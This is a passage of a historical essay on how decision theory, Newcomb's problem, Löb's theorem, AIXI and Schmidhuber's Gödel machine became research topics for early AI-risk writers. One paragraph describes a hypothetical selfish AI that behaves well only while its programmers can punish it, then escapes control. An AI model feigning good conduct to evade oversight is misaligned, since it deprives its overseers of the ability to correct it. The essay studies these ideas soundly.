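# How decision theory and reflective stability became research subjects in the early AI risk community, 2003–2014

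## Background: Newcomb's problem, self-modifying machines and the limits of self-trust

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Between 2003 and 2014, a small group around the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, studied how a machine should make decisions if it can rewrite its own decision-making program, a version of the question that philosophers and economists had mostly left alone. The group hoped for what it called Friendly AI, a highly capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. Since a machine that can rewrite itself might change its goals, the group wanted to know which ways of deciding would survive self-editing, and on what grounds a machine could trust its modified self. Its members drew on two older and largely unrelated literatures: the philosophical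 dispute over a two-box puzzle called Newcomb's problem, and a set of theorems on what a system of mathematical proof can establish about itself.

Most of the work appeared outside journals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), wrote first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a forum he started in February 2009 and seeded with his old posts. Marcello Herreshoff worked with him on mathematical logic. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the cryptographer Wei Dai had been posting related ideas since 1999 to everything-list, a mailing list about theories of everything. Gary Drescher published a book, *Good and Real*, in 2006 and later joined discussions on LessWrong and on a private mailing list for decision theory. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev posted much of their work on LessWrong.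 Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, both mathematically trained, did their best-known work of the period near its end, in forum posts, workshops and technical reports.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change the contents.

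| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nearly all decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility: it weights the value of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. They disagree about which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that you perform the act, so the best act is the one that would be the best news about how things are. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would come about if you performed the act, holding fixed everything the act can't causally affect, so the best act is the one with the best effects. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the distinction in 1978, and the Stanford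 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes their contrast as one between an act's auspiciousness and its efficacy.

Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of chooser, and count a dollar as one unit of utility. The evidential sums are:

- one box: *p* × 1,000,000
- two boxes: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The second line holds because someone who takes both boxes gets the thousand for certain and the million only if the predictor was wrong. Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × *p* exceeds 1,001,000, or when *p* is above 0.5005. With a 95 per cent accurate predictor, the expected values are 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both. An evidential agent will therefore leave the thousand behind even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

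The causal agent's calculation does not depend on *p*. Let *q* be the probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Taking one box is worth *q* × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000, because the choice has no influence on *q*. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, even if the predictor is perfect. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this choice by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and has your interests at heart. She will signal you to take both boxes whether it is full or empty, so you know her advice before she gives it.

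Oddly, an evidential agent would pay to keep that friend away. Once it sees the contents, its choice no longer gives it evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. It can foresee this, so with a 95 per cent accurate predictor it expects about $51,000 if it has to look. If it pays $100,000 to avoid looking and then takes one box, it expects to end up with $850,000.

Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*, also found a split, with 39.0 per cent favouring two boxes and 31.2 per cent favouring one. Yudkowsky favoured one box. Critics have disputed his reasons, which he summarised in the slogan that rational agents should win.

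### The smoking lesion and the Prisoner's Dilemma

One could simply adopt EDT if Newcomb's problem were the only case, but the smoking lesion is the standard reason not to. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A gene (in some versions a lesion) causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should give it up.

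*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns a value of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to abstaining without cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to abstaining with cancer, so smoking adds 1 whether or not you get cancer. Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't. Then the evidential value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so the evidential agent abstains. But the agent either has the gene or lacks it, so abstaining doesn't improve its health and only spares it a piece of bad news. If *c* is the probability that you will get cancer, which your choice doesn't affect, the causal value of smoking is 1 − 10*c* and that of abstaining is −10*c*. The causal agent therefore smokes, and most people who work through the case think it is right to.

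Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". The gene works by producing a desire (the tickle), which you can notice before you choose. Once you have noticed it, you learn nothing more about your genes from your choice, so the two probabilities become equal and the evidential agent smokes after all. Philosophers still disagree about whether introspection is enough for this. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that it is, on an adequate model of deliberation. But proponents of the defence generally take it to recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem as well, which undermines the case for EDT for anyone who favoured it because it wins the million.

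In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) replaced cigarettes with chewing gum because readers who know that smoking kills have trouble reasoning as if it didn't. In his version, a gene makes people prone both to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum, but chewing gum helps protect against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Yudkowsky used the case to press a question that Nozick had asked in 1969 and later writers had mostly dropped. Many people want to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also want to chew the gum, and the question is whether any difference between the two problems justifies this or whether these people are merely inconsistent.

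Yudkowsky distinguished Newcomb's problem from the gum problem by whether an agent would want to precommit, or bind its later choice in advance. Even a causal agent would gladly bind itself to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, because the binding causes the predictor to fill the box. No agent, causal or otherwise, gains by binding itself in adulthood to avoid gum, because the gene has been there from birth. This shows that the two problems have different structures, which Gibbard and Harper had denied, though it does not settle which act is rational once the boxes are on the table.

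The third case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, comes from game theory. The police hold you and your partner in separate cells, and each of you must confess or stay silent. The table gives your prison sentence for each combination of choices.

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| You stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". Defecting shortens your sentence whatever your partner does, by three years if your partner also defects and by one year if your partner stays silent. Two people who both reason this way serve five years each, though they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

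If your partner thinks much as you do, she may make the same choice as you with some high probability *r*. You then expect 5*r* years if you confess and *r* + 8(1 − *r*) years if you stay silent. At *r* = 0.8, that is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, and silence gives the shorter expected sentence whenever *r* is above two thirds. An evidential agent therefore stays silent if its partner is similar enough. A causal agent confesses even when its partner is a perfect psychological twin, because its silence cannot cause hers. This makes the dilemma a Newcomb problem in which each prisoner's choice serves as the prediction of the other's. Such close similarity is implausible between humans but ordinary in software, because two computers can run the same program.

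### A machine that can edit itself

In his 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky observed that an agent with free access to its own source code can easily precommit, and that this changes what the old dispute over Newcomb's problem is about. Such an agent can become a one-boxer before the predictor arrives by changing a line of code, whereas a person has to rely on willpower.

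Suppose an AI that follows causal decision theory expects to face the predictor next week and can edit its own code today. If it leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes, the predictor will have foreseen this, and the AI will collect $1,000. If it edits its code so that it takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, the predictor will read or infer the new code and fill the box, and the AI will collect $1,000,000. Because the edit comes before the forecast, it causes the AI to get the million, so the edit is better by $999,000 by the AI's own causal standard. If the predictor has already made its forecast, the edit gains nothing and the AI takes both boxes.

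So a programmer who installs CDT should not expect it to still be running a month later. This matters in practice even to someone with no opinion about which choice is rational. It also explains why the group posed its problems from a program's point of view. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that set out his own proposal, Wei Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and to work out what output Y to choose.

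A decision procedure has *reflective consistency* if an agent using it would not choose to replace it with a different one. CDT lacks this property because a CDT agent that expects to face a Newcomb problem would choose to replace its procedure. Yudkowsky devised a problem called Newcomb's Soda to show that EDT lacks it too. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Everyone who got the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In past trials, 90 per cent of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and likewise for vanilla. When choosing an ice cream after drinking the soda, an EDT agent picks chocolate, for an expected $900,000 against $101,000. Before drinking, however, it would prefer to bind itself to vanilla and so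 override its own later choice, because a decision made then is no evidence about which soda it will receive. At that point the expected values are $501,000 for vanilla and $500,000 for chocolate.

Reflective inconsistency is not proof of irrationality. If a hostile being that could inspect an agent's reasoning threatened to kill the agent's daughter unless it chose between two boxes by alphabetical order, any sensible agent that could rewrite itself to choose that way would do so. Yudkowsky granted this and tried to restrict the test to problems in which the payoff depends only on what an agent decides, not on how it decides. He also conceded that he knew of no general, formal way to compare the expected utilities of two decision algorithms, so one could demonstrate inconsistency only one problem at a time.

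The group wanted an AI to have the broader property of *reflective stability*, meaning that its goals and its way of deciding persist as it modifies itself and builds successors. The wiki entry *reflective stability* distinguishes this from reflective consistency using the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. The entry uses "reflectively consistent" a little more loosely than the definition above, and counts a satisficer as consistent because it will approve another satisficer as its successor. But a satisficer may also approve a maximiser, an agent that always takes the plan with the highest expected utility, since a maximiser's results can be expected to reach the threshold too. The satisficer is therefore not reflectively stable, because nothing keeps it to its present way of deciding. An agent that cares only about the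 number of paperclips has stable goals, because it judges successors by how many paperclips they would make, and successors that cared about something else would make fewer.

Besides wanting to keep its goals, the paperclip agent must be able to tell whether new code will pursue them. It could test the code, but tests cover a finite number of situations, and a successor that builds its own successors will meet many that no one tried. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, which is why proof appealed strongly to the group. Suppose the successor also acts on the basis of proofs. To approve it without checking each future decision in advance, the present agent needs to know that what the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent must use that system to show that whatever the system proves is true.

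### What a formal system can prove about itself

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, counting up by one, addition, multiplication and induction. "PA proves A" means "there is a proof of A from these axioms". A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

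The sentences of PA are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how they can express facts about proofs. Every sentence and every proof is given a code number. Whether the number *n* codes a valid proof of the sentence with code number *m* is then a question of arithmetic, which PA can express. So for any sentence A, PA has a sentence that amounts to "some number codes a proof of A". Logicians abbreviate it □A, and read the box as "it is provable that". □A is a sentence inside PA, whereas "PA proves A" is a statement we make about PA from outside.

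The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists three facts about the box on which everything else depends:

- P1: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. (A proof is a finite object, and PA can verify it.)
- P2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (Put a proof of "if A then B" together with a proof of A, and you have a proof of B.)
- P3: PA proves □A → □□A. (This is P1 again, now established within PA; the full argument takes about a dozen pages.)

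Mathematicians trust that whatever Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true. For a given sentence A, this trust can be written as □A → A, which says that if PA proves A, then A is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA can prove □A → A only when it can also prove A itself, which answered a question Leon Henkin had raised three years earlier.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

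*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which Yudkowsky drew with Herreshoff and posted in August 2008, uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone could show within Peano arithmetic (PA) only that "if PA proves the conjecture, then it is true", they could turn that into a proof of the conjecture itself. Similarly, if PA proved "if 1 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

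The proof of Löb's theorem follows the same pattern as a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. The joke starts from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then the conditional it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable", which turns the paradox into a theorem. It needs a sentence that refers to itself, and the diagonal lemma, another of Gödel's devices, supplies one. For any property of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

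Assume that PA proves □A → A. Each numbered line below is something that PA proves.

1. S ↔ (□S → A). The diagonal lemma provides such an S, which in effect reads "if I am provable, then A".
2. □(S → (□S → A)). Take the left-to-right half of line 1 and apply P1.
3. □S → (□□S → □A). Apply P2 twice to line 2.
4. □S → □□S. This is P3.
5. □S → □A. Combine lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → A. Combine line 5 with the assumption that □A → A. The assumption enters only here.
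7. S. Line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1, so S follows.
8. □S. Apply P1 to line 7.
9. A. Lines 6 and 8 give it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, predates Löb's theorem but follows from it in a few lines. Write ⊥ for some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥, "⊥ is not provable", expresses PA's consistency. In ordinary logic "not X" is equivalent to "if X, then a falsehood", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. This has the form □A → A, with ⊥ for A, so if PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. The same holds for any consistent system with mechanically checkable axioms whose provability box satisfies P1 to P3, including the much stronger set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject.

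Löb's theorem applies only when PA has proved □A → A, so the correct formula for it is □(□A → A) → □A. The post that introduced the cartoon guide contained a puzzle based on the usual mistake, which is to overstate the theorem as (□A → A) → A. By elementary logic, this version implies that if A is not provable, then A is true. Since nobody can prove that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1. The error is to treat □A → A as a supposition. Line 8 of the proof applies P1 to line 7, and P1 works only on what PA has proved outright, not on what follows from a temporary hypothesis. PA does prove the correct formula, and logicians have built a compact calculus called GL around it. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL captures every general law of provability in systems like PA, which later made it a convenient tool for working out what programs will do when they search for proofs about one another.

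A natural response to Gödel's theorem is to add PA's consistency to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system trivially proves that PA is consistent, but the theorem applies to it too, so it cannot prove its own consistency. Repeating the step gives an endless series of systems, each of which can prove the consistency of those beneath it but not its own. To approve a successor as strong as itself, an AI needs a proof of its own system's consistency, which is missing at every level. Yudkowsky mentioned the point in one parenthesis in the 2008 post, remarking that it "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs".

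## The "Golden Law" of 2003: choosing for every copy of the same decision process

In February 2003, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (the AGI list) that an agent fitting a well-known mathematical definition of an ideal agent would do badly in a cooperative game against its own clone. He called the principle behind the argument the Golden Law. It is the central idea of timeless decision theory, which people on LessWrong began to discuss six years later.

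### AIXI and its bounded version

The ideal agent was AIXI, developed by Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which he first issued as a technical report dated 17 January 2003, Hutter (2007) notes that decision theory tells an agent what to do if it knows the true probabilities governing its environment. He designed AIXI for the case where the agent doesn't know those probabilities.

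On each turn, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing these responses as a hypothesis. It gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2^−*n* and drops any program whose output conflicts with what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some future date. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which will ever produce an output.

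AIXI-tl is the version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs at most *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps per turn. In Hutter's construction, each candidate program outputs actions and an estimate of its expected reward. AIXI-tl admits a candidate only if it finds a proof that the estimate is never too high, and on each turn it follows the candidate with the highest estimate. Yudkowsky later described the length and time limits as restrictions on the agent's hypotheses about the world, which is less precise but doesn't affect his argument. A member of the AGI list explained, in an unsigned message that Hutter reproduced in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, that AIXI-tl is provably about as intelligent as any program within the length limit, up to constant factors. The writer warned that these constants could be enormous, since they include the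 time needed to try every other program first.

AIXI-tl has about 2^*l* programs to try, so each turn takes it roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 100, that is about 10^30 times as long as any single program may run. AIXI-tl is therefore far too slow to be one of the programs it tries.

### The game against a clone

The argument began as a dispute about safety. Ben Goertzel, who led an AI project called Novamente, thought that programmers could learn what they needed to know about AI morality by experimenting with young systems. Yudkowsky replied that a selfish AI might behave well while its programmers could still punish it, so their mistaken theory would seem to work until the AI was too powerful to stop. He chose AIXI to test people's intuitions because its definition is complete, so anyone who wrongly judged it safe could not defend that judgment by promising to add a feature later.

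Yudkowsky also made a narrower claim, unrelated to morality, that humans could easily earn the maximum reward on a class of physically possible problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle. Shane Legg, another member of the list, guessed that he meant asking AIXI to judge Gödel-type statements. Yudkowsky said no, arguing that humans have no special access to the truth of such statements and that AIXI-tl could learn from its rewards to mark them true, probably more reliably than people do.

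He was considering a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. A person and their duplicate are in separate cells, facing the sentences used earlier: one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and, if only one confesses, zero for the one who confesses and eight for the other. Each can reason that the other is thinking the same thoughts and will reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then one year each or five years each, so both stay silent.

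AIXI-tl has no direct way to reach this conclusion. It can't simulate its clone, which is too big to fit within *t* and *l*. But size can't be the whole explanation, because people can't fully simulate themselves either, yet they can think "that is another one of me". In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) attributes the difficulty to the agent's structure. AIXI's hypotheses describe programs separated from it by a barrier that only actions and sensory data cross. AIXI itself is never part of the world they describe, so it can't draw conclusions about its own computations by watching a twin's. One reader suggested giving a group of AIXI-tls cameras and mirrors so that they could discover that they resemble one another. Another replied that a full model of an AIXI-tl is too large to be among its own hypotheses, so a full model of its duplicate is too.

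This doesn't quite show that AIXI-tl will confess. One very short program within its limits produces the rule "the other player always makes the same move as I do". The rule gets the mechanism wrong, since the clone isn't watching and copying, but it predicts the clone perfectly. Suppose AIXI-tl gives this rule a weight of *w*, and otherwise considers the clone equally likely to confess or stay silent whatever AIXI-tl does. It then expects *w* + 4.5(1 − *w*) years from silence and 5*w* + 2.5(1 − *w*) years from confessing, so it stays silent if *w* is above one third. If the game is repeated, every round in which it stays silent will support the rule. Yudkowsky conceded that AIXI-tl might happen to cooperate in this way in simple games. He expected it to do worse than people in complicated ones, but had not proved it.

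The argument also doesn't contradict any of Hutter's theorems. Hutter had described AIXI to Wei Dai's everything-list in April 2002, and in the passage quoted in *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002), he assumes only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI violates this assumption. The guarantee for AIXI-tl compares it with other programs in the same environment. But in the clone game a human faces a human and AIXI-tl faces AIXI-tl, so changing the player also changes the environment. This defence preserves the theorems but gives up the claim that AIXI is ideal everywhere, which was the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. Hutter has since worked on the issue himself, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states several commonly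 alleged failures of AIXI as an agent inside its own world and proves that they occur, mainly for a variant that also predicts its own actions.

Goertzel first replied that he neither saw nor believed what Yudkowsky claimed. He added that he hadn't had time to think hard about AIXI, and that missing something about it was weak evidence about Novamente, which his team understood far better. This was a fair point, since nobody was going to build AIXI-tl. But Yudkowsky thought that someone who couldn't find the flaw in a completely specified agent was unlikely to find it in a half-specified one.

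### The law and its two forms

Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he had found the flaw by noticing that AIXI "can't handle Golden correlations", a term he had explained to only two people. He explained it to the list in a reply to Dai, and restated it on 20 May 2003 on the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. *Re: Status of Superrationality* (Yudkowsky, 2003) states the descriptive form of the Golden Law, that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes in different places give identical or correlated outputs. This factual claim is hardly controversial. For example, two calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other.

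The prescriptive form is the controversial part. Under it, you should choose as though you were determining the "Platonic output" of a mathematical object, and not just the behavior of one physical body. The object is the rule your decision-making embodies, which takes you from your situation to your choice. Many physical systems can carry out the same rule, as many calculators carry out addition, so when you work out what to do, you are working out what the rule gives in all of them.

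In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, a causal agent treats the copy's choice as fixed and so confesses. The copy does the same, and each serves five years. An agent that follows the Golden Law treats both choices as the result of one common rule, so it has no separate uncertainty about what the copy will do. It serves one year if the rule gives "stay silent" and five if the rule gives "confess", so both it and the copy stay silent.

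Yudkowsky stressed that the Golden Law does not imply altruism, and that a wholly selfish agent will cooperate with its copy to shorten its own sentence. If the two minds are only similar, the correlation is weaker, and the agent has to estimate whether it exceeds the two-thirds threshold worked out earlier.

The copies don't have to act at the same time either. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that forecasts your choice well enough must have worked through something very like your decision process yesterday. If the process gives "one box", it gave that answer yesterday too, and you get $1,000,000. If it gives "both boxes", you get $1,000. Yudkowsky's rule covers every instance of the process, past, present or future, which is why he called his approach timeless.

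### Hofstadter and Dai

Yudkowsky presented the Golden Law as a generalisation of superrationality, an idea the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had introduced in *Scientific American* and in his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*. Hofstadter reasoned that a symmetric game has one rational answer, which all rational players will find, so each player should choose the answer that would be best if everyone gave it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that answer is cooperation. When he put a one-off version to twenty friends and acquaintances in 1983, fourteen defected.

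That result points to a weakness of superrationality as advice for people. The argument requires the players to think alike, and human players mostly don't, or don't know that they do. Copies of a program meet the requirement by construction. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, in which Oesterheld later applied the idea to distant civilisations, likewise limits it to sufficiently similar opponents. The setting had also changed, though the mathematics stayed the same. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Hofstadter's Superrationality* contrasted Yudkowsky's exotic cases, in which machines have inhuman goals, with dangers that the public of Hofstadter's day already took seriously, such as nuclear war and pollution.

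The other debt was to Dai, who had earlier proposed a formula for expected utility that says nothing about causes. For each possible state *s* of the multiverse (everything that exists, at all times), take its utility U(*s*), weight it by the probability that *s* is the actual state if you choose action *a*, and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* is actual, if *a* is chosen) × U(*s*)

If the other prisoner is an exact copy, the formula assigns zero probability to states in which the two choose differently, so silence is the better choice under it. In May 2003 Yudkowsky called Dai's version "even simpler" than his own, as though the two were equivalent.

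Whether they are depends on what "if *a* is chosen" means. If it means "given the news that *a* is chosen", Dai's formula is evidential decision theory, and someone worried about a cancer gene should give up smoking because smokers tend to have the gene. Yudkowsky's wording suggests a different answer. A gene that causes a craving is not another instance of your decision process, so controlling the output of the process would not control the gene, and you may as well smoke. He did not discuss such a case in either message, and he gave no procedure for working out which facts depend on the output and which are only correlated with it. He first offered one in 2009, using causal graphs.

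### The objection from game theory

On the AGI list, Dai pointed out that game theorists did not generally accept superrationality as a valid decision principle, and asked why Yudkowsky expected advanced minds to use it. Yudkowsky answered that Dai's formula already contained it.

Hal Finney, a programmer active on several of these lists, made the same objection on the Extropians list in May. He agreed that two cooperators do better than two defectors, but said that game theorists still regard cooperating as irrational. He compared the case to Newcomb's problem. He thought the usual causal argument for taking both boxes was sound, and that the one-boxers' greater winnings showed only that irrationality is sometimes rewarded.

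Yudkowsky replied on 20 May that game theorists had often been slow to see that an "irrational" act with a higher payoff was rational. He wrote that solving Newcomb's problem takes "a timeless formulation of decision theory", which would include the ordinary theory as a special case. He said that he disagreed with the consensus about what rationality is, and that any sane person who wasn't a game theorist would choose as he did.

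The appeal to sane people is weak, since Nozick had found them almost evenly divided over Newcomb's problem. The appeal to payoffs doesn't answer Hal Finney's point, because Finney had already granted that the irrational act can pay more. Yudkowsky needed a reason to judge a way of choosing by how well its users do, and he did not argue for one at length until 2008. The consensus did not change in the meantime. In *Superrationality* (2006), a post to the same community, Finney recalled meeting Hofstadter and being reluctant to ask whether he still believed in an idea that nearly everyone had rejected for over twenty years.

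### Dai's list and Drescher's book

Others were approaching the idea from different directions. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's first relevant message to everything-list to 21 January 1999. It was about the probability of being one observer and not another if everything that could exist does. Dai's answer, later known as UDASSA, weights each observer's experience by the length of the programs that produce it, much as AIXI weights its hypotheses. UDASSA is not a theory of choice, and the timeline treats it only as an apparent precursor of one. Finney, who wrote up UDASSA on his website, came closer to the idea in a message of 17 July 2002, ten months before he put the orthodox case against it to Yudkowsky. Dai later judged some of the ideas in that message "pretty close" to those behind timeless decision theory.

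Dai returned to the subject on 29 March 2006 with a message headed "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure". The heading already describes the decision-maker as a piece of mathematics, as Yudkowsky had with his Platonic object. Dai later called the message an early form of his 2009 updateless theory.

MIT Press published Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* on 5 May 2006. Drescher, a computer scientist, wanted to explain how choice can make sense in a universe where physical law fixes everything in advance. He argued that it is sometimes right to act for the sake of something your action does not cause, as long as it would be true if you acted that way. He defended this even for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. You can see the million, which the predictor put there only because it foresaw that you would leave the thousand behind, and Drescher argued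 that you should still leave the thousand. His position differs from evidential decision theory, because an evidential agent takes both boxes once it has seen inside. He applied the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma and based an account of ethics on it, in which you have a reason to treat others well even when they cannot repay you.

Dai later told the members of everything-list, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, that he was spending most of his online discussion time on LessWrong and had written a series of posts there about decision theory. Drescher proposed his own theory in a LessWrong comment on 20 August 2009, a week after Dai posted his.

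## The 2004 objection to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

AIXI-tl searches through other programs, but it cannot change its own search procedure. In September 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss institute as Hutter, published *Gödel Machines*, which described a design without that restriction. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can even replace its goals, but only after proving that the replacement is better by its current goals. In theory, this is the reflective stability that Yudkowsky wanted. But in October 2004 Yudkowsky argued that the machine could not justify a natural kind of rewrite, replacing its proof-checker with a faster version.

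### How the machine works

The initial code has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, including AIXI-tl. A proof searcher looks for improvements, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and costs, whatever the programmers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The axioms also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The code can store a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

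The search for a rewrite goes as follows.

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It gives shorter programs more time, and it raises the time limits from round to round so that no program can hold up the rest.
2. Each program may propose new code for the machine. It can extend its proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has read from its own memory. Invalid steps are therefore impossible.
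3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*. For some time *t*, this theorem states that switching to the new code at *t* has higher utility than continuing with the present code.
4. If it is, and *t* has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the new code at *t*. The new code may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the problem solver is AIXI-tl, which has to finish an enormous set-up phase before it acts, and the environment gives a reward every time the machine presses a lever. A short proof shows that abandoning the set-up and pressing the lever yields more reward, so the machine rewrites itself to do that. In such a simple environment, it may also delete its proof searcher, since searching takes time away from pressing.

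Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This follows because each rewrite is compared with continuing to run the present code, which includes everything that code would do later, including any better rewrite it would find. A rewrite that gained a little now but ruled out a much larger gain later would fail this comparison.

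The theorem guarantees less than its name suggests. It covers only rewrites that the machine makes, and there may be none. It also requires axioms that are accurate as well as consistent. Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, and the machine could then validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, and remarked that humans could not do much in such cases either.

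People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes its first rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is useful, taking all later rewrites into account. This works only if the machine can find such proofs.

### Trusting a new verifier

Yudkowsky raised his objection on the AGI list and on SL4, a mailing list about smarter-than-human AI. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that to switch to a new proof-verifier, a Gödel machine must apparently prove that if the verifier accepts a statement P, then P is true.

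The value of a new verifier comes from the rewrites it will approve, so the machine has to trust proofs it has not yet checked. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this if the old and new verifiers use the same axioms. The machine can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, and it has not yet found the future rewrites, so it has proved nothing about them.

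Goertzel and Dai both thought that Yudkowsky was requiring the machine to prove too much. Goertzel suggested that it need only prove that, whenever the new verifier accepts P, either P is true or the old verifier would also have accepted P. Dai pointed out that a new prover is meant to be faster, not to prove new things, so the machine would need to show only that the new prover proves exactly what the old one does. Löb's theorem does not prevent this. For example, if the old verifier needlessly reads each line twice and the new one reads it once, a proof that they accept the same things does not need to mention truth.

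Yudkowsky replied that proving a faster version equivalent to the current one does not prove that it is better. He imagined a Gödel machine whose problem solver keeps pressing a button that delivers something like a painful electric shock. A version that did the same thing twice as fast would deliver twice as many shocks. The same applies to verifiers. Suppose the old verifier would approve *n* rewrites in the machine's remaining life and the new one 2*n*, and let *g* be the average change in utility per rewrite. The speed-up is worth *n* × *g*, which is positive only if *g* is. Proving that the verifiers are equivalent does not establish the sign of *g*. To establish it, the machine has to assume that its present verifier works.

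This reply succeeds against the design as Schmidhuber wrote it, since the target theorem requires higher utility. He also described a relaxed version in which a rewrite only has to avoid making things worse, but twice as many shocks would fail that test too. His example of an easy proof was that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher would be worth the little time it took. He did not give the proof, and this is the kind of case in dispute.

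### Yudkowsky's patch and Dai's axioms

Yudkowsky then sketched a repair. The machine would use expected utility to judge rewrites of everything except the verifier, assuming that the verifier accepts only correct theorems. A new verifier would pass a separate test if it accepted only what the old one would accept. He was not sure that the assumption was legitimate, and he warned that because he had not formalised the scheme, it might contain a catastrophic flaw.

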